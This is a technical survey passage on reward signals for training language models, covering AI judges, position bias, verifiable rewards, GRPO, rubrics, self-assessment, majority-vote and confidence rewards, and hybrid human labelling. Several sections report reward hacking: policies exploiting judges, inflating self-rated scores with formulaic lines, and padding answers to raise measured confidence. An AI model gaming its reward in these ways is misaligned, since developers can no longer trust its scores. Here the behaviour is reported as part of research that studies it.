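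A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the judge's prompt. The reward model was 77.9% accurate with the basic prompt and 74.2% accurate with the detailed prompt with reasoning, yet people preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction. The judge's own agreement with people was higher for the preferred policy, at 78.0% with the detailed prompt and 76.1% with the basic one. This is only one pair of policies, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of its time, higher scores on the original RewardBench also went with worse results from RLHF.

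A reward model's accuracy matters more when the model only selects among finished answers than when it is used for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven tests, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results. Benchmark scores are a weaker guide for reinforcement learning, so a developer who plans to use it probably needs to train a trial policy and have people look at its answers.

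### Judge size and position bias

Labelling tens of thousands of pairs is cheaper with a smaller judge model. Lee and colleagues measured how much label quality drops with a smaller judge by labelling the same summary pairs with three sizes of PaLM 2. They also swapped the order of the two summaries and counted how often each judge chose the same position both times, which meant it had preferred a different summary each time.

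| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident. These pairs are easier, so the largest judge's 78.0% is not directly comparable with the 73–77% that people achieved on this dataset.

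The direction of the bias also differed between judges. When the largest judge chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first 94% of the time, while the smallest chose the second 99% of the time. A fixed correction for one judge would therefore make another worse, but averaging scores over the two orders works for both. If a judge gives 0.90 to whichever summary comes first, summary A gets 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other, and the average of 0.50 shows no preference. If the judge gives A 0.90 when A is first but gives B only 0.70 when B is first, A gets 0.90 and 0.30, and the average of 0.60 still shows some preference for A.

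Position bias may explain most of the smallest judge's poor performance. If it did no better than chance on the pairs where it chose the same position after the responses were swapped, its agreement on the remaining pairs would have been 79%, compared with 80% for the middle judge and 84% for the largest. This rough calculation probably overstates the small judge's ability, because the pairs where it chose the same response both times were presumably the easiest.

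Newer judges still need the same precaution against position bias. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses GLM-5.1, a far more capable model than PaLM 2, as its judge and takes the majority of three verdicts with the positions rotated. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), win rates from a 235B judge still depended on which answer came first.

### The same-size judge and direct scoring

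Lee and colleagues also used PaLM 2 XS, which agrees with people only 62.7% of the time, to label the summary pairs, and trained a policy of the same size on its labels. The reward model reached just 66.4% accuracy. Surprisingly, people preferred the policy to SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labels came from the largest judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. After length correction, both figures were 59%.

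Averaging the two orders probably helped by turning many of the small judge's position-driven errors into labels near 0.50, which have little effect on the scores. It would not remove a bias toward long summaries, and the fall from 68% to 59% after correcting for length indicates that the policy learned partly to write more.

Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model. In direct scoring, which they call direct-RLAIF, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 as the policy produces it. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one and rescaled linearly to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36. The weighted average can distinguish two answers that would both get a 7 if the judge printed only its most likely score.

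When PaLM 2 XS scored summaries directly during training, people preferred the resulting policy to the SFT policy 74% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. They preferred it to a policy trained with a reward model on the same small judge's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction. One likely reason is that direct scoring avoids the reward model, which can add its own errors and become less accurate as the policy changes.

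On helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model, direct scoring beat SFT 66% of the time. A model can apparently identify a better answer more reliably than it can produce one, at least on easy tasks like these. This is a modest form of self-improvement, and Lee and colleagues did not test how long it could continue.

Direct scoring moves computation from labelling to training, because the judge has to run on every answer the policy samples. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used four machines with eight GPUs each to train policies of 4B to 8B parameters, and another four such machines to run the judges. A full training run took about 120 hours.

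### Judges that reason before scoring

Asking PaLM 2 for an explanation improved its agreement on summaries by a point or two at most. Developers have since trained judges to reason, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict, and the gains are larger. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B judge that gives an instant verdict, reflects in writing and then gives a final verdict. Reflection raised its accuracy from 90.5% to 92.8% on RewardBench, from 74.8% to 84.2% on RM-Bench and from 65.2% to 71.6% on JudgeBench.

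Most comparisons don't need reflection. Zhu and colleagues found that the gap between the judge's probabilities for A and B predicts well whether its instant verdict is right. They let the verdict stand when one option was at least about 150 times as likely as the other, and asked for reflection only on the rest. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks was 76.8% with no reflection, 81.1% with this rule and 82.9% with reflection every time. The saving is worthwhile because a thousand tokens of reasoning can make a label several times more expensive. The finding also supports using soft labels, since it suggests that a judge's probabilities indicate how far to trust its verdict.

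Liu and colleagues directly tested whether reasoning judges train better policies. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as correct and trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters to imitate it. Some judges learned to output a score immediately, and others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning first. The two kinds showed similar agreement with gpt-oss-120b on held-out answers, which is the usual test of a judge.

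An 8B Llama policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge eventually got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the judge was a 14B model that didn't reason, the policy's scores from gpt-oss-120b fell as training went on, even as its scores from the judge kept rising. This is the accuracy puzzle again, with a much bigger effect. However, some of the high scores came from policies that had learned to exploit the judges. The experiment also used gpt-oss-120b in place of human judgement throughout, so it doesn't show which policy people would have preferred.

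The reasoning judges also needed access to the stronger model's reasoning during training, and judges trained with reinforcement learning alone were less effective. This limits the method to teacher models whose reasoning is available.

### Where judges still go wrong

Older benchmarks had become too easy to show which of the good judges were better. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. On most prompts, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time, rather than 50% as it would be with two answers. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The results below are from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

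| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The row for ties covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

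Skywork's 8B reward model, trained specifically to judge answers, scores higher on average than two much more general models but 12 points lower than Gemini in maths. All three do worst at judging whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly. Developers who choose a judge by its average score could easily pick the wrong one for their data. The factuality scores also deserve some caution, because two language models decided which answers were accurate and Malik and colleagues checked only a sample by hand.

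Comparing model judges with human judges shows weaknesses that a benchmark of right and wrong answers can miss. UltraFeedback's judge, GPT-4, already had trouble with reasoning. On coding, maths and logic answers, it recorded fewer ties and more losses for a 13B policy than human judges did, and when an expert worked out the correct answers, they supported the human judgements.

The 235B judge in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* had an easier task because its prompt included the correct answer. It compared two chains of reasoning for correctness, soundness, clarity and efficiency, and could also rate them equally good or equally bad. Its verdict matched the majority of experts 65–67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.55. The paper calls this reliable, which seems too strong a claim for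 labels used directly in training.

Other checks are too small to show much. *Towards Spec Learning* tested GLM-5.1 on three sets of pairs with known labels. The model recovered 70% of 20 maths labels, 60% of 20 truthfulness labels and 65% of 40 labels from a question-and-answer site. Random guessing would match or beat the truthfulness score, 12 out of 20, about one time in four, although the paper describes all three results as clearly above chance. A rival commercial model got 80% on truthfulness and 50% on maths.

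AI judges can also agree with people about which model is better and still produce bad labels. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared a reasoning model's stories with another model's. People preferred the reasoning model's stories 58.0% of the time, and a panel of five AI judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. Both would rank the reasoning model first, but a policy trained on the panel's labels would learn that its style nearly always wins, when people preferred the other story in about two comparisons out of five. Using a panel did little to prevent this, because every judge leaned the same way and three of the five were the same Llama model with different prompts.

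## Automatic checks, rubrics and self-assessment

A short program can mark some answers without a human or AI judge. It can compare the model's final answer to a maths problem with a stored one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. It can also check whether the model followed the precise instructions that AI judges handle badly. Developers call the score a verifiable reward, and training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

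In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) told the model to put its final answer to each grade-school maths problem in a box, using a standard typesetting command. Their program compares the last box with the stored answer, after removing commas, currency symbols and units, and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A correct solution without a box therefore gets 0, so part of what a model learns early on is how to present an answer.

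A stored answer has a big advantage over a preference label because it can score any number of new responses, whereas the label only compares two particular ones. The stored answer therefore stays useful as the policy changes. But someone has to supply it, and Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that this takes expert solutions in maths and thorough test suites in coding. Many tasks have no such answer, since no program can check whether advice is tactful or a summary reads well.

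The check also doesn't assess how the model reached its answer. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4B model from Alibaba, with the correct answer included in the prompt, then replaced it with a random answer at test time. The model trained on exact matches had learned to rely heavily on the supplied answer and wrote reasoning to justify it, even when it was wrong. A second version, rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer, still got over 80% right.

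### Learning from a group of answers

GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training, turns its comparison of each answer with the rest of the group into a number, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token in the first and fourth answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely, so a good step in a failed answer gets the same penalty as the mistake that made it fail.

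A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are correct. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Rentschler and Roberts don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so weights questions differently according to their difficulty.

If all four answers get 0, the mean is also 0 and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the group, and the same is true if all four get 1. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training a model with a reward that was always 0 and finding that its accuracy didn't change.

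This is a serious problem for a small model that rarely succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of n answers contains no success with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of solving the problem | All 8 answers wrong | All 16 wrong | All 64 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

At a 1% success rate, about nine in ten groups of sampled answers waste computation. Developers can sample more answers, which takes more computation, or start with easier problems. A stronger model might learn a lot from the same problems, so a training set that works for a 70B model may be nearly useless for a 1B one.

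Training on problems that are too easy also wastes effort. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, for 20 passes through MATH, a set of competition problems. The share of problems for which at least seven of eight sampled answers were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on separate problems stayed at around 72%.

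The extra passes also reduced the variety of solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after five passes would have saved three quarters of the training and preserved more of that variety.

### Rubrics

For questions with no single checkable answer, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this on medical and science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from a reference answer to each question, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. Each criterion has a fixed weight set by its category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls to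 avoid.

A judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table below applies three criteria from the real rubric to two invented answers.

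| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Says that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | met | met |
| Reward | 2.0 in total | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Answer B gets the dose wrong but scores almost as well as answer A, even though the question was about the dose. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. As an alternative, they show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked better in their experiments.

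Partial credit does help with groups of answers that would otherwise give the model nothing to learn from. If four answers all get the dose wrong, a simple check would give each one 0. The rubric could give them 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 and 0, so a model too weak to get the dose right would still learn which of its answers was closest.

### Do rubrics improve a small model?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The most informative comparison used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

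| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as the doctors' rubrics, as long as the AI had a good reference answer to work from. This suggests that experts could spend their time writing answers and leave the criteria to a model. Showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the answer into a rubric added another 4.2.

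Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed ratings with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. In another of their experiments, a setup that seems almost the same as the 35.9% run scored 37.2%, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

HealthBench also favours rubric-trained policies, because it uses rubrics for grading and because GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the policies. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids both problems. On that test, a policy trained with science rubrics still scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain ratings, but this gain is much smaller than the one on HealthBench.

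The details of the rubric mattered less than one might expect. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at anticipating typical mistakes. The wording of the pitfalls may also be at fault. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and reward answers that meet them. But the pitfall in their published bicarbonate example describes a failure to mention the risks of rapid correction, so a judge that read it literally would reward an answer for leaving those risks out.

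Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic list of criteria, such as being concise and correct. They don't have to come from a large model. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini and 31.9% for a 7B Qwen model. Rubrics help small judges most. With a 7B judge, they raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points and nearly closed the gap with larger judges.

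Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubric methods, describes work that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. In that work, the combination performed better than either method alone.

### A model that judges its own answers

Rubrics and judges usually come from a stronger model. Letting the policy assess itself is cheaper. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a model using its own judgements of its answers as feedback. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *TTRL* that this early work dealt mainly with following open-ended instructions. Nothing outside the model corrects its judgements, so if it overrates long answers, it will train itself to write longer ones and then rate those highly too.

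Rentschler and Roberts studied this danger directly in maths, where they could compare the model's assessment of its own answers with whether those answers were correct. In their method, reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME), the model solves a problem, then receives the problem and its own solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

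If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for one solution and 0.6 for another, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.51. Their mean is −0.31, so the advantages are +0.20 and −0.20. The second solution becomes less likely even though the model assigned it a better-than-even chance of being right.

Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 30% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and soon passed 90%. Over six runs of each, its accuracy stayed close to that of an otherwise identical model trained on the correct answers. Since it improved so quickly, it could presumably do most of the maths before training. It made little difference whether the judge was the current policy or a frozen copy of the original, but with some other 3B and 4B judges, accuracy peaked and then declined.

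Self-assessment also failed when Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, as the model learned to write text that it would rate highly. Its solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Accuracy still collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the policy and three frozen models from different developers, because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted. When the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable. At 1%, which is 75 answers in a set of 7,500 problems, it declined only slightly. Stopping training early also avoids the collapse, but a developer needs some correct answers to know when to stop.

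Rentschler and Roberts also tested whether the training carries over to new tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 questions from eight reading-comprehension datasets, then tested it on FaithEval-Counterfactual, where the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow the passage. They rewarded one version only for exact matches, and another also for answers that the model itself judged the passage to support.

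| | Eight training datasets (held-out questions) | FaithEval-Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| Exact matches | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Exact matches and self-assessment | 57.0% | 70.4% |

The extra reward raised scores on the new task by 8.6 points and lowered them on the old ones by 5.1. Most of that loss came from a single dataset, DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, lower than before training. The FaithEval questions were new to the model, but the self-assessment had already rewarded the behaviour they test, since the judging prompt's standard was whether the passage supported the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Rentschler and Roberts didn't test a model trained on self-assessment alone here, so the result supports adding self-assessment to a reward for correct answers but is little evidence of how well label-free training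 transfers.

### Majority vote as the answer key

Zuo and colleagues replaced the stored answer with a vote. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the answer key. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The model votes again each time the question comes up, so the key improves if the model does.

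Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a much harder competition. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. However, the models trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, so the scores are hard to compare with ordinary test results. This kind of training suits a developer who only needs good answers to a fixed list of questions.

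On AIME, the vote was right only 37% of the time at first, yet Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and out of 20 answers, three are 12, two are 7, and the other 15 are wrong and all different. The answer 12 wins the vote, but the 15 other wrong answers still correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct.

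That percentage is misleading, though. Only three answers receive a reward of 1, and all three are wrong. GRPO gives them an advantage of +2.38 and gives every other answer −0.42, including the two correct ones. Training reinforces a wrong answer whenever the vote is wrong, and the vote was only 37% accurate when training began, so this happened on most of the questions.

Accuracy may have improved anyway because the model had more basic faults to fix. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 36.3% of the medium ones. A model that does worse on easy questions than on medium ones is probably failing for reasons other than the maths. After TTRL, it got 71.2% of the easiest questions right, and the average length of its answers to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest questions, where the maths matters more, accuracy rose only from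 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL fails when the model knows too little about the task.

Voting has no built-in way to recover from a popular mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that rewarding the most common wrong answer increases its share of the next vote. Eventually all the answers may agree, in which case every advantage is zero, so the mistake stays.

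That work proposes checking the votes with an outside tool, which restores real verification where a suitable tool exists. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts only strong majorities and uses negative labels to rule out some answers. A strict threshold should catch uncertain votes, but it can't catch an error the model makes consistently. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still have no formal account of when these votes are reliable.

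### Confidence as the reward

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses no answer key. It rewards the model for being confident in its own answer. Confidence is measured by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the answer's tokens.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score −½ × (log 1.8 + log 0.2) = 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. GRPO uses these scores in place of the usual rewards.

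Zhao and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 MATH training problems and tested them on separate problems and two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. They also tried majority votes for the 3B model.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 3B, correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
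| 3B, majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| 3B, confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| 1.5B, before training | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, correct answers | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% | 32.8% |
| 1.5B, confidence | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 29.6% |

The majority vote matched the correct answers almost exactly in maths, this time on questions the model hadn't trained on. Confidence did slightly worse in maths but better on three of the four coding comparisons. The 1.5B model's huge gains came mostly from learning to write coherent responses. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so almost any reward for coherent text might have helped.

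Confidence and correctness often go together, but a model rewarded for confidence can score well with wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence, the policy learned after about 100 updates to raise its average confidence by adding an extra problem it had already solved to the end of its answers. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy was used to measure confidence.

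But updating the scorer is not a dependable safeguard. Rentschler and Roberts also used the current policy as the judge, and the judge still failed after long training. Confidence might be harder to exploit than a yes-or-no question, or Zhao and colleagues might have stopped training before the problem appeared.

### When random rewards work

Shao and colleagues cast doubt on many of these results by training models on rewards that contained little or no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of maths problems, changing only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

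| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But on Llama and OLMo models of up to 8B parameters, uninformative rewards brought little improvement or made the models worse.

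Their explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code when solving problems. It did this in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

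Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits by coin-flip rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random advantages should cancel out. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. Beyond that point, rewards no longer raise it, but penalties still lower it. A token that starts at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops rewards from raising it. Over many random updates, this favours common habits over rare ones. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, although some runs still rose or fell by chance.

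Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen many of these problems in pretraining, so the later training may have helped it recall their answers. A third view is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit more in general. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in pretraining learned from identical answers with identical random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the mechanism, whatever it is, depends partly on what the model has already learned.

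### Controls for training without labels

A gain on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes gave a 27.1-point improvement, but random rewards gave 21.4 points, so only the remaining 5.7 points can be credited to the votes. A fair test needs a control run with random rewards and the same prompts, settings and number of updates. Ideally, it would also use test questions written after the model's pretraining. On AIME 2025, which meets that condition, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

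Testing one base model isn't enough either, because the gain from random rewards varies widely between models. When Shao and colleagues repeated TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen but often failed to improve the others. Zuo and colleagues later reported gains on several more non-Qwen models, including a rise from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two teams used different setups, and their disagreement is unresolved. Tests on Llama still need the control, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two logic tasks.

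The evidence for Intuitor is stronger than its reliance on Qwen suggests, because Zhao and colleagues also report gains on Llama and OLMo models, and random rewards made training collapse in their setup. The rubric experiment used only Qwen2.5-7B and did not test random rewards, but it compared several informative rewards on that model. Gains that the model would make even with random rewards could inflate all of the scores, but they would not explain why rubrics beat plain ratings by 12 points. That advantage might be smaller on another model.

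## Using human labels only where they help most

People and AI judges make different kinds of mistakes, so mixing their labels can work better than using either alone. A careless labeller's mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of labels, but a judge that overrates long answers does so every time. People share some biases too, so this is a difference of degree.

A human label is worth paying for when the person is more likely than the judge to be right about that pair. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 90% of the 800 easy ones right but 40% of the 200 hard ones, while people get 85% of both kinds right.

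| Pairs that people relabel | Expected correct labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| 200 easy pairs | 790 |
| 200 random pairs | 810 |
| 200 hard pairs | 890 |
| All 1,000 pairs | 850 |

Collecting human labels only for the hard pairs gives a better dataset than collecting them for every pair, at a fifth of the price. But a developer doesn't know in advance which pairs the judge will get wrong.

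### Predicting the best split

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, describe HyPER, a method that learns which kinds of pairs to send to people. They first built MultiPref, a set of just over 10,000 pairs labelled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4, so that they could build many training sets from the same data, using the human label for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest.

They couldn't train a reward model on every possible split, since 10,000 pairs can be split in 2^10,000 ways. Instead, they trained reward models on a sample of splits, scored each model on RewardBench, and fitted a much simpler model to predict the score. The simpler model's inputs are counts of the pairs sent to people that have certain features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers.

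The simpler model is a quadratic regression, which can represent a benefit that grows and then shrinks. In an invented version with one feature, let h be the number of complex prompts sent to people, in thousands:

predicted score = 70 + 4h − h².

Sending 2,000 complex prompts to people raises the predicted score from 70 to 74, but sending 4,000 brings it back to 70. With a linear formula, the best choice would always be to send all of these prompts or none. HyPER generates many candidate splits, predicts a score for each and keeps the best, without further reward model training.

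In the blog post *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda (2024) reports that a mixture with about 37% human labels beat a fully human-labelled set on MultiPref. Miranda found similar patterns on three existing datasets, HelpSteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on either source of labels alone.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity, such as a request with several constraints. Miranda suggests that the judge can handle simple prompts, while the most complex may be just as hard for people.

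The size of the gain is less certain, because HyPER chose its mixtures to score well on RewardBench and was then tested on it. When the reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the gain was only 2–3%. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also points out that the experiments don't cover policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. HyPER needed both human and AI labels for 10,000 pairs before it could reduce the need for human labels, so it reduces labelling overall only if the same predictor works on later datasets, which tests on other datasets suggest it can.

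### Looking for the judge's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), look for individual labelling mistakes and start with no human labels beyond a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They then score the same pairs with this reward model and subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.

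A reward model mostly learns the patterns that run through many labels. If a label goes against those patterns, the difference will be small or negative, even though the reward model trained on that label. The researchers sort the pairs by this difference and treat them according to where they fall. With invented numbers:

| Score difference | Likely state of GPT-4o's label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
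| +3.1 | Correct | Keep it |
| +0.6 | Uncertain | Often leave it out of the next round |
| −0.4 | Doubtful | Ask a person |
| −2.8 | Wrong | Reverse it without asking anyone |

The cut-offs are the points on the sorted curve where the differences start to change sharply. The next reward model trains on the reliable AI labels and the human ones, with each human label typically repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh it. The new model's scores determine a new ordering, and people check another batch. The researchers ran this process on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to relabel everything.

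On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy on held-out human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as when the examples to label were chosen at random on the Anthropic data, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries.

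Both the human labels and the way they were used mattered. In a smaller test on the Anthropic data, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but no repetition or filtering.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the SFT model.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on Anthropic data | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
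|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its filtering, which removes noisy labels that a fully human dataset would keep.

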